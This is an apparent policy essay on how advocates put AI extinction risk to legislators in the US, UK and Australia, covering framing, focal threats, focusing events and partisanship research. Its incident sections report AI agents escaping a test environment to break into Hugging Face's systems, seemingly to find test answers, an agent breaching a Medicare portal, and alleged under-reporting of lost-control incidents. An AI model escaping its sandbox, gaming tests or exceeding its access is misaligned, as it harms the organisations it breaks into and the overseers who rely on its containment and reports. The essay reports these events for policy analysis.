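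In a comment on Akash's account, someone who had worked on AI policy in Washington objected that the members of Congress with the least power are the easiest to meet. Akash agreed that committees, and especially their chairs, largely decide which bills advance. ControlAI's total may have the same problem, since a backbencher's signature counts as much as a committee chair's.

Party mattered less than these advocates might have expected. In London, leticiagarcia found that a politician's background, such as technical training or experience of regulation, usually mattered more than party. Akash's four allies were three Democrats and a Republican, too few to support a conclusion. Green-Lowe did rewrite his model law in April 2025 to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on government officials. Perhaps party has more effect on which remedy politicians will accept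 than on whether they will listen to the warning.

More recent events are mixed. At a House roundtable in April 2026, a Republican compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*, while a Democrat feared that Congress would fail to act until "the house is on fire", according to an article on the website of Rep. Min's office. But that September, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Republican senator Josh Hawley demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, while Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was reportedly planning a bill to ban superintelligence.

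### The case for a softer opening

Many advocates prefer to start with something closer to a politician's existing work. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, advises its American volunteers to connect the issue to each legislator's priorities and committees. Green-Lowe's organisation attracted new staffers with events on AI and music or AI and education. He found that any close look at AI tended to bring up its dangers.

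The best argument for raising risks that fall within an office's responsibilities is Akash's experience. Staff believed him about extinction but did nothing, partly because it was nobody's job. An aide to a senator on the banking committee can do something about cyberattacks on banks that same week.

Softer openings may also produce more public pressure. A commenter on leticiagarcia's post complained that AI's critics sound too technical and too apocalyptic for ordinary people to care, and doubted that politicians would spend time on an issue their constituents never raise. Voters who would ignore a warning about superintelligence may turn up to oppose a data centre that raises their electricity bills. The few signatures that ControlAI gained from 10,000 emails fit this view, although its supporters' emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025 and so had less time to have an effect.

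Fear of ridicule is a weaker reason to avoid mentioning extinction. García Martínez and Akash had both heard that politicians would reject such talk, but this mostly did not happen in the meetings they got.

ControlAI replies that softer arguments win support for policies that don't address the danger. On its page about its American work, it says it does not support measures that fail to address extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres. Trump's June 2026 order is a good example of the problem, because it selects models only by their cyber capabilities. Green-Lowe makes a similar complaint about a 2024 Senate bill that covered AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction but not AI systems with goals of their own.

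But a law against AI-designed pathogens could still prevent a catastrophe. It is inadequate only to people whose main fear is loss of control. Telling politicians bluntly about extinction also doesn't guarantee a law that matches the warning, since ControlAI's shutdown amendment would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The two approaches also suit different situations. An advocate can explain extinction risk step by step in 45 minutes, but not in a leaflet. Nobody seems to have tested the two openings against each other on politicians. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment compared messages about competition and ethics but did not include one about extinction. ControlAI could fill much of this gap by randomly varying the first paragraph of its emails.

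### Leading with a fear that is not the main one

Even if a softer opening works better, it may not be honest. On his 2023 trip, Akash included loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it his main point. He later said he would emphasise it more if he did the trip again. He felt that the culture among AI safety advocates in Washington discouraged him from saying plainly what he believed. He distinguishes between advocates saying what they think and saying whatever the audience will like. He concedes that some people in Washington would lose influence if they were completely direct.

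An advocate who is seriously worried about both cyberattacks and loss of control can reasonably and honestly start with cyberattacks when talking to a finance minister. This approach becomes misleading if the minister leaves with a false idea of what the advocate wants, or if the advocate exaggerates a danger they don't much care about to win support for a law they want for another reason.

Hiding a concern about extinction also has practical drawbacks. Politicians who discover the advocate's real motive may stop trusting that advocate, and probably others too. The resulting law may also fail to address the advocate's main concern, because a minister who has only heard about cyberattacks has no reason to include loss of control.

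ControlAI mostly meets this standard. It states its main fear at the start and publishes its aims. But the British statement calls only for binding regulation, while ControlAI also wants licences for training powerful models and a ban on superintelligence. An MP who signs has not agreed to either policy, so ControlAI should not count the signature as support for them.

A simple rule would be for advocates to start with the point the listener is most likely to follow, but to state their main fear before asking for anything. Stating it takes about a minute of a 45-minute meeting.

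## Which threat gets leaders to act?

Leaders rarely decide alone, so an advocate who wants to open with the danger a leader will most readily accept as real needs one that ministers and advisers with different priorities can also agree on. In 2026 that was usually cyberattack. Measures against cyberattacks may also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, depending on how officials write them.

### Focal points

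In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how people can coordinate without talking. He asked a group where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not arranged a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person chose the booth because they expected the other to think of it, although it has no special merit as a meeting place. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. The idea also applies when people's interests partly conflict, as long as they all prefer some agreement to none.

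A focal threat does the same job in an argument about AI. Suppose that three advisers have to bring their prime minister one joint proposal, and that they rank the dangers like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence adviser | A rival's lead | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
| Health adviser | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Mass job loss |
| Economic adviser | Mass job loss | Cyberattack | A rival's lead |

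Suppose a prime minister's three advisers each rank a different danger first, but all rank cyberattacks second. If each adviser insists on their first choice, each plan would have only one supporter and the prime minister would get no proposal. If each will accept a plan against either of their top two dangers, all three would support a plan against cyberattacks, while only the health adviser would support one against biological weapons. Cyberattacks would also beat each of the other three dangers head-to-head, by two votes to one.

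Real advisers don't show each other their rankings. They have to guess what their colleagues would accept, and may keep quiet to avoid standing alone. A well-publicised break-in makes it easier to guess and to speak up, because everyone has seen it and knows that the others have too. But an adviser whose main fear is loss of control could agree to the resulting plan and then find that it does nothing about that risk.

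### Five candidates

The table compares five threats that advocates could build their case around. The entries are judgements, and a government could respond to any of the threats in other ways.

| Threat | Visible evidence | Ministry that owns it | Appeal to left and right | Policy it leads to | Does the policy touch loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Break-ins, some by AI agents | Interior, finance, cyber agencies | Strong on both sides | Model testing, breach reporting | Yes, if it covers agents acting without orders |
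| Biological weapons | Expert warnings, company tests | Health, defence | Potentially strong on both sides | Checks on DNA orders, limits on dangerous models | Slightly, through model testing |
| A rival's lead | Competitive Chinese models | Defence, commerce | Stronger on the right | Chip export controls, or fewer rules at home | Rarely, and it can make the danger worse |
| Loss of control | Agents escaping test environments | None, except AI institutes | Supporters on both sides, but experts disagree | Monitoring, shutdown powers, licences, treaties | Yes |
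| Mass job loss | Layoffs, disputed statistics | Labour, finance | Worry on both sides, different remedies | Retraining, benefits, taxes | No |

Cyberattack has the advantage of clearly being some official's responsibility. Bessent could take up the threat to banks as part of his job as Treasury secretary. Almost all other ministers also run computer systems that an attacker could disable, so they have their own reasons to join in.

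Biological weapons could kill far more people, and health and defence ministries already prepare for outbreaks. But leaders have to take it largely on trust that AI adds to the danger, because publishing a convincing demonstration could help an attacker.

Job loss needs the least explaining to voters. Heinrich and Witko (2024), as summarised in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report that AI had not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies by March 2026, even though new technologies have often caused political conflict. Parties might therefore find common ground on jobs. But policies for job loss, such as retraining and unemployment benefits, would not help anyone regain control of an AI system.

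Loss of control is a harder threat to get leaders to act on because no ministry is obviously responsible for it and experts openly disagree about it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare arguments about AI by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and checked whether one person could hold both. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about extinction, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs. An economist can believe that AI will destroy many jobs and still be optimistic about employment, but there is less room for compromise about whether humanity will survive.

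Koçak and colleagues found that opponents seldom disagreed about present facts and instead disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, including how quickly AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. The study's sample of podcast guests was small and may not be representative, but the finding helps explain how an incident might or might not change a leader's mind. A break-in by AI agents gives both sides a new fact, but if engineers repair the damage within days, an optimist can take that as proof that people can recover from AI failures.

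### Focusing events and securitisation

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the aftermath of hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that affects a particular place or group. The public and policymakers also have to learn of it at almost the same time, which gives officials and companies little chance to keep it quiet.

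In his account, an event matters more when an organised group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers had long wanted better protection against earthquakes and could explain after each one what to do. Protection against hurricanes had fewer such advocates, and politicians tended to concentrate on relief for the victims. This suggests that the same AI incident could lead to very different laws depending on who had drafted a proposal beforehand.

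Securitisation occurs when an issue comes to be treated as a matter of survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority declares that a danger could destroy something people value, such as the state. If the relevant audience agrees, the government can use measures that people would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The declaration can succeed whether or not the danger is real, and it doesn't require an incident.

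Presenting AI as a matter of survival calls for caution because of the extra powers it can give a leader. *Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) argues that citizens may follow their party when they judge a foreign threat, and accept losses of civil liberties if the party's politicians call for them in the name of security. A leader's supporters may therefore accept broad powers over AI that make everyone else suspicious.

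### The Mythos preview

Securitisation describes Anthropic's April 2026 warning about Mythos better than Birkland's definition of a focusing event does. A few officials came to see the model as an urgent threat to national security and persuaded others in government. The warning doesn't meet Birkland's definition because it concerned what a model could do, not something that had happened, and because insiders understood it well before the public did.

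The United States responded fairly quickly but weakly. It issued a voluntary order about two months after the warning, then imposed export controls that applied only to Anthropic and ended within weeks.

By late May, Australia had also warned its departments that frontier AI was creating a "vulnerability storm". The advisory, issued under the Protective Security Policy Framework, told them to apply basic cybersecurity consistently. It may have been a response to Mythos, but the timing alone doesn't show that.

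### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well AI agents could find and exploit software flaws. Its agents got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They were active there for about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and believed the agents were looking for the answers to the tests. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

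The attack comes close to Birkland's definition because, although it did little harm, it showed that worse was possible, and most people heard about it within days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

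Interest then spread across both parties. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes senators' separate demands that OpenAI provide information. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that one of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing called "Rogue AI", which Altman declined to attend. At the hearing, Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

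California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general is asking a judge to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, and to fine it $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The fines would mean little to OpenAI, but an order on testing could directly address loss of control.

Congress had not passed a law in response by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety, led by members of both parties, that plans to act as a rapid-response group after incidents. A Democrat was also rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats had won both chambers in November's elections, so if the bill passes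 in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the attack contributed.

The Hugging Face attack alarmed Trump's aides but led only to the voluntary accord in the White House. The attack reached more people than Mythos had, and more people in Congress and the states took action, but the president still did not accept a binding rule.

### The Medicare breach

In June an OpenAI agent that was gathering data on public medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. It also accessed some private files of general Medicare data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

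OpenAI didn't notice until August. It told the government in September through a low-level public email inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, a week earlier. Officials therefore found out before the public did, which Birkland's definition excludes, but only shortly before.

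Australia's response was stronger than anything the American government did after Hugging Face. By 25 September ministers were considering making breach reports compulsory (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). Within days they had told departments to urgently check their outdated computers (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). On 10 November Anthony Albanese, the Labor prime minister, accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. He promised a regulator that could test models independently and impose significant penalties.

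The government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company criminally liable for not stopping its AI system from doing serious harm. Home affairs minister Tony Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

Albanese's plan is less firm than it sounds. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as asking the government to "consider" compulsory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. Albanese plans to introduce legislation in 2027, but Parliament could still weaken it.

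Even so, the smallest of these incidents led to the most ambitious government plan. One reason may be that it affected a public service almost every Australian uses. Albanese's government was also already working on AI rules, which it had announced in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* before the public knew about the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, so Albanese faced little resistance on that point. Trump would probably not have responded to the same breach by creating a new regulator.

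### The China frame

People who dislike regulation pay attention to a rival's lead in AI. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to be the leader in AI. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to something gets it done.

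Some people who fear catastrophic risk have benefited from leaders' concern about China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, a policy Transformer traces partly to Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Amodei has also called for tighter controls. The 2022 restrictions are binding rules on a key input to advanced AI, and warnings about extinction alone have never led to comparable rules in Washington.

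Under Trump, the same rivalry became a reason for fewer rules. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, David Sacks said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's order. A year earlier, opponents of a California bill on safety testing had warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website. Liu reported that senators at the Senate's hearing on rogue AI again split over whether slowing down would give China the lead.

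Fear of China doesn't even guarantee export controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell a powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A scandal at Nvidia in November 2026 revived support for restrictions, and the House leaders of both parties backed adding them to a defence bill. Such controls may give American companies more time to make AI safe, but nothing requires the companies to use the time that way.

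*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains how racing could make loss of control more likely by leaving developers less time and money for safety research, making it harder for rivals to cooperate, and limiting public debate through secrecy. Officials who think that coming second is intolerable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The race argument also affects debate in both Washington and Beijing. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 Shanghai conference said America's stated aim of "global dominance" made it very hard to argue for guardrails in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly concludes that the arms-race argument undercuts international coordination.

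Transformer doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence, because the government's main AI plan focuses on using AI across the economy. Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed organisations that shaped Biden's chip policy, which ties it to one side of the debate. Even if China is racing, neither Beijing nor Washington gains from an AI system it cannot control. Wang (2026) notes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the talks Trump and Xi agreed on in May 2026 were one of the few concrete results of their summit.

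An advocate who gets a meeting by talking about China needs an answer when the leader asks why America should slow down. Such a leader would accept talks with China more easily than domestic rules alone, because talks could lead to limits on China too.

### Experiments on race framing

A survey experiment published in 2019 tested some of these arguments on the American public. All participants read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short article with one of three messages: that America should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, or that the race could increase this risk and people should use AI for all humanity.

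*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that only one of three messages clearly changed opinions. The plain warning about war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with investing more in military AI by 27%. The message about humanity also mentioned war but quoted Stephen Hawking, and it had no clear effect. Since only one message worked, the result could reflect the wording, the messenger or chance. People also saw little conflict between military investment and cooperation with China, so their support for one hardly predicted their view of the other.

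Voters' answers depend heavily on how a poll frames the question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if America might lose its lead as a result. An older poll by America's New Majority Project asked whether rapid American development or Chinese leadership in AI was the greater risk to American safety. A plurality chose Chinese leadership, and the pollsters concluded that this threat could soften support for restrictions, which gives opponents of regulation good reason to frame the question that way.

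In the more recent *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They chose unsafe development more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. This pattern comes from a game and from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up flukes. If leaders react similarly, telling them that they are losing to China could make them more reckless. Since Trump believes America is ahead, an advocate could try telling him that the lead leaves room for safety tests.

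### Making a distant risk feel near

Leaders may also neglect a danger because they can't picture it affecting them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to change this in *The As-If Machine*. Participants spent six or seven minutes writing a story about their own lives with help from AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about a long wait for a doctor after cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites, and several participants realised how much they relied on card payments. Comparison groups read a story by an expert or wrote about something unrelated.

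The personal stories made both risks feel closer than the expert's stories did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the personal stories affected policy views much more for satellite security (0.54) than for science funding (0.16). Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because fewer people had firm opinions about satellites, although the experiments also differed in other ways. The team measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted.

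Neither experiment involved politicians or an AI catastrophe. The nearest equivalent for a leader would be an exercise in which ministers run their own departments during an attack by AI agents. The details would have to be credible, since one participant dismissed the satellite scenario as "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some participants also became too absorbed in their own difficulties to keep thinking about policy, so the exercise should include the decisions that could have prevented the attack.

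### Why waiting for an incident is a poor plan

Governments did much more after visible break-ins than before them. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater warned that it may take AI "killing people" before anyone tries to curb it, The Straits Times reported. Waiting for a worse incident is risky for advocates who fear a permanent loss of control, because they might not get a second chance.

Smaller incidents may also fade from memory. The Hugging Face incident stayed in the news for over four months, but later breaches, hearings and lawsuits helped keep it there. And a government that copes with a minor incident may become overconfident. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, which was fair given what the agent took, but the breach had gone unnoticed for about two months.

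Another problem is that blame tends to settle on one company. California's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of OpenAI's culture. If he is right, changing OpenAI might be enough, and rival developers can carry on as before. Hawley's proposal to hold all developers liable is better here, but it still relies on payment after the damage is done.

Incidents can also produce narrow rules, much as the Mythos warning led to an order that covers only cyber capabilities. Officials can avoid this, as Australia's review did by proposing reports on "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. Such a rule could cover an AI system that deceived its developers without breaking into anything.

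Advocates can instead have a broad draft and a sponsor ready beforehand, as Kingdon's model suggests. Reporting rules are a sensible place to start, because companies currently decide how much the public learns. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested that claim, but if it is true, leaders have heard about only a third of the incidents that might have changed their minds.

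## Can the case be made to left and right without becoming partisan?

A draft law that is ready for the next incident still needs votes, usually from more than one party. Advocates have so far interested both left and right in AI risk, mostly by giving each side its own reasons, and senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley now warn about it. The evidence that tailoring arguments to each side changes minds is mixed, and agreement about the danger tends to weaken once someone proposes a specific remedy.

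### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the listener's values instead of the speaker's. It draws on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In surveys, American liberals give more weight to care and fairness than conservatives do, and conservatives give more weight to the other three.

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, had 308 Americans read one of three texts, which described the harm people do to nature, how dirty and contaminated the environment has become, or the history of neckties. Conservatives who read about contamination scored 0.6 points higher on environmental concern than those who read about harm, and 0.4 points higher than those who read about neckties. The answers of conservatives who read about contamination no longer differed clearly from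 those of liberals, who responded about the same way to all three texts.

The technique also worked on other issues and on liberals. In Feinberg and Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), conservatives were 0.58 points more favourable to same-sex marriage, on a five-point scale, after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans than after reading about equal rights. Liberals were 0.52 points more favourable to military spending when the article presented the armed forces as a way out of poverty rather than a source of national greatness.

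Few people appeal to the other side's values without help. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered successful writers entry to a $50 prize draw. Only 9% appealed to a conservative value, while 34% contradicted one. Of 84 conservatives given an equivalent task, 8% appealed to a liberal value.

The "conservatives" in these experiments were only slightly conservative, however. The average participant leaned left, and Feinberg and Willer estimated the effects for someone one standard deviation to the right of that average. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, where 4 is the middle, that person would score about 4.4 in the environmental experiment and about 4.9 in the experiment on same-sex marriage. Most Republican politicians are probably well to the right of both.

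Later results are mixed. *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019) reviews supportive studies on topics from immigration to vaccines. In one field experiment, canvassers arguing for abortion rights door to door were persuasive when they used a value the resident had already expressed. But the review also lists several studies with inconsistent results, and a well-known success has since failed to replicate. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden, 2016) reported that conservative language made conservatives more favourable to protecting the environment. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the research and found that conservative language did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives in either of its two studies.

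One reason may be that researchers guess people's values from their politics. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, conclude that moral reframing on climate change works when the communicator does not make wrong assumptions about the audience. An advocate preparing to meet a leader may be able to avoid such assumptions, because the leader's speeches and staff can reveal what the leader cares about. The argument may not need to be moral, since *Framing Morality*, a systematic review, found that other appeals sometimes persuaded people as well or better.

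All these experiments tested citizens, not leaders. Stanford News (2015) suggested that the method could help politicians find common ground, but Feinberg and Willer recruited their participants through online advertisements, a website for paid tasks and a list of university alumni. A president who likes an argument still has to consider donors, party colleagues and the next election. The closest evidence from politicians comes from Zelizer, whose briefings had the most effect on bills that already suited a legislator's ideology.

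### Family, faith, workers and Big Tech

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who calls himself a conservative and a patriot, tailored the case to a conservative audience at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. Several senior Trump administration officials and Republican senators also spoke there. Miller said little about extinction because he had found that many people think it too speculative or distant. He asked the audience to suppose that humanity survived, and described what superintelligence would still ruin.

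He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area programmers instead of their parents' values. If machines did all the work, he argued, husbands would no longer be breadwinners and every family would depend on welfare. He also said young people would prefer AI companions to marriage, and developers who talk about creating a god would be creating a false one. He added that a nation that guards its borders against immigrants should also guard them against machines that will take its jobs and never assimilate. He wanted governments to stop all development of superintelligence and the public to ostracize anyone who tries to build it.

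AE Studio, a company that researches how to make AI follow human intentions, appealed to similar values but asked for something very different. Around the time of the 2024 election, its staff told Republican lawmakers that keeping AI under human control is conservative in the most basic sense, because it preserves what earlier generations built. But they said this did not require slowing down. They proposed a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make American AI both safer and more useful. AE Studio could benefit from the funding, since it does this kind of research. Getting conservatives to worry about AI is therefore not enough to win their support for a particular policy.

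Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, appeals to conservatives' distrust of technology firms. In the Townhall article *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, he argues that these companies silenced conservatives during the pandemic and should not be given free rein. He warns that advanced AI could let Big Tech and the government track citizens and punish dissent. He also invokes Ronald Reagan's stand against Soviet communism and lists Hawley and Steve Bannon among those who have already joined the cause.

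Bannon and Hawley are populists, and their main complaint is that a few very rich men are making decisions for everyone else. In his speech at the 2025 conference, Hawley warned about what AI would do to American workers. Both want binding rules for developers.

Sanders, on the left, objects to many of the same companies. He expects their owners to keep the gains from AI while workers lose their jobs, so he has proposed a shorter working week and a tax on robots. He and Steinhauser both distrust Silicon Valley's power, but Steinhauser complains about its "left-wing leanings" and Sanders about its billionaires.

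Religious teachers usually start from human dignity. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that AI poses new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour. A Vatican document published that January warned that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry. These ideas can reach both left and right because they include both Miller's false god and Sanders's concern for workers. That does not mean they will persuade. Feinberg and Willer suggested in 2013 that talk of caring for God's creation might win believers over to environmental protection, but they did not test this.

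### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement that people from most of these camps signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it. So did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

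The signatories agree on less than this list suggests. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists have reached a consensus, how governments would detect a secret project, or what they should do about existing AI systems. Some signatories would presumably welcome superintelligence once it was safe, while anyone who considers it a false god would still object. A former Obama official and a nationalist broadcaster may want very different things from a treaty with China.

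Still, the statement calls for more than the 2023 sentence on extinction did, and it lost some important supporters as a result. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the earlier text but not this one.

### Four ways an issue becomes partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied American state politics when neither party had a settled position on AI. They surveyed 129 legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four cases in which Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed laws on AI between 2019 and 2022.

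| Legislators' view | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Formal government regulation is the best approach | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

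Only about 43 of the respondents were Democrats, so the small gaps mean little. The large gaps concern the police, the military and how formal regulation should be. Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy field the issue enters.

An Idaho bill shows how much the definition of the problem matters. It covered software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters first warned of racial bias, which opponents called a theoretical problem. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and emphasized that nobody could see how it weighed its factors. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. Two years later, a Colorado debate about AI in insurance centred on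 racial discrimination and ended in a party-line vote.

This favours presenting loss of control as a new problem, because the parties have no long-standing disagreement about it, as they did about the civil rights provisions in Biden's order. But narrowing the problem can mean dropping protections. In Idaho, defendants did not get the protection against bias that the original bill would have given them.

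The choice of policy tool can split a coalition that agrees on the problem. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties voted to require employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021, a group of Republicans voted against a new bill that required some employers to report applicants' race. Jacobson and colleagues call the earlier agreement a possible "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have seen a light rule as a first step, and Republicans as a way to prevent anything stronger. On catastrophic risk, both parties might likewise support incident reports and independent tests, then split over a licensing agency that could stop a company from training a model.

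Who testifies also matters. No academics testified on the Colorado insurance bill, which divided insurers and chambers of commerce from civil rights and consumer groups. A year later, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and more Republicans voted for it than for the insurance bill. Legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects, so scientists seem well placed to present the case on AI risk.

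Businesses that AI threatens can help too. A bail insurers' association, whose members would lose money if judges released more people without bail, was central to drafting the Idaho law. Banks that fear AI-led cyberattacks could play a similar part in Washington. But today's AI companies, whose heads can phone the president, would probably be stronger opponents than the facial recognition company that fought the Colorado bill, which had little experience of lobbying.

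The fourth trigger is the policy field an issue ends up in. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the existing field where a proposal has the best chance. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so it did not become just another fight about crime. In Britain, ControlAI's allies similarly tried to add a shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. In the United States, it is probably safer to address AI risk through cyber defence than through military policy, given how far apart the parties were on autonomous weapons.

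None of the four laws dealt with catastrophe, so these applications are only inferences. The survey had a response rate of about 2% and predates ChatGPT, and the case studies leave out bills that failed. Jacobson and colleagues also think the opportunity for cooperation has been shrinking since 2022, as AI has become tied to existing partisan disputes and companies have organised their lobbying.

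### A hoax and a ban

A clear party cue can override careful wording. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen asked American students to judge a welfare proposal. When he told them which party backed it, they followed their own party whether the proposal was generous or strict, and they believed they had judged it on its merits. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope told Republicans that Trump took either a liberal or a conservative position on the same policies. Many moved towards whichever position they heard was his, especially those who knew little about politics.

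Cues have limits, since people given detailed information about a policy also use it. But voters notice how politicians treat one another as well as what they support. Willer told Reasons to be Cheerful that when leaders cooperate less and show more hostility, the public becomes more partisan too.

Trump called the danger a hoax in September 2026, the same month that Sanders was reportedly preparing a ban on superintelligence. Research on cues suggests this should make Republicans less worried about AI and Democrats more worried. No published poll or experiment seems to have measured the effect yet, and the findings on partisanship from Battiston and colleagues and from Pew are too early to show it.

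The effect may be weaker than usual in this case. Trump signed a safety accord later the same month, so his supporters have heard both that the danger is a hoax and that he has acted on it. They also hear warnings from Bannon and Hawley. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by telling some Republicans about the hoax remark, others about the accord and the rest about neither, then asking them all whether they support binding rules.

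### The climate warning

Climate change shows how partisan an issue can become. As a presidential candidate in 1988, the Republican George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Within a generation, climate change had become one of the issues that most divided Republicans and Democrats, and Donald Trump was calling it a hoax.

Advocates' language may have contributed to the partisan split over the environment. Feinberg and Willer had assistants rate 232 opinion articles on the environment from three national newspapers. The writers appealed most to care and preventing harm, which matter more to liberals than to conservatives. This is consistent with environmentalists mostly addressing their own side, but it does not show that their language caused the split.

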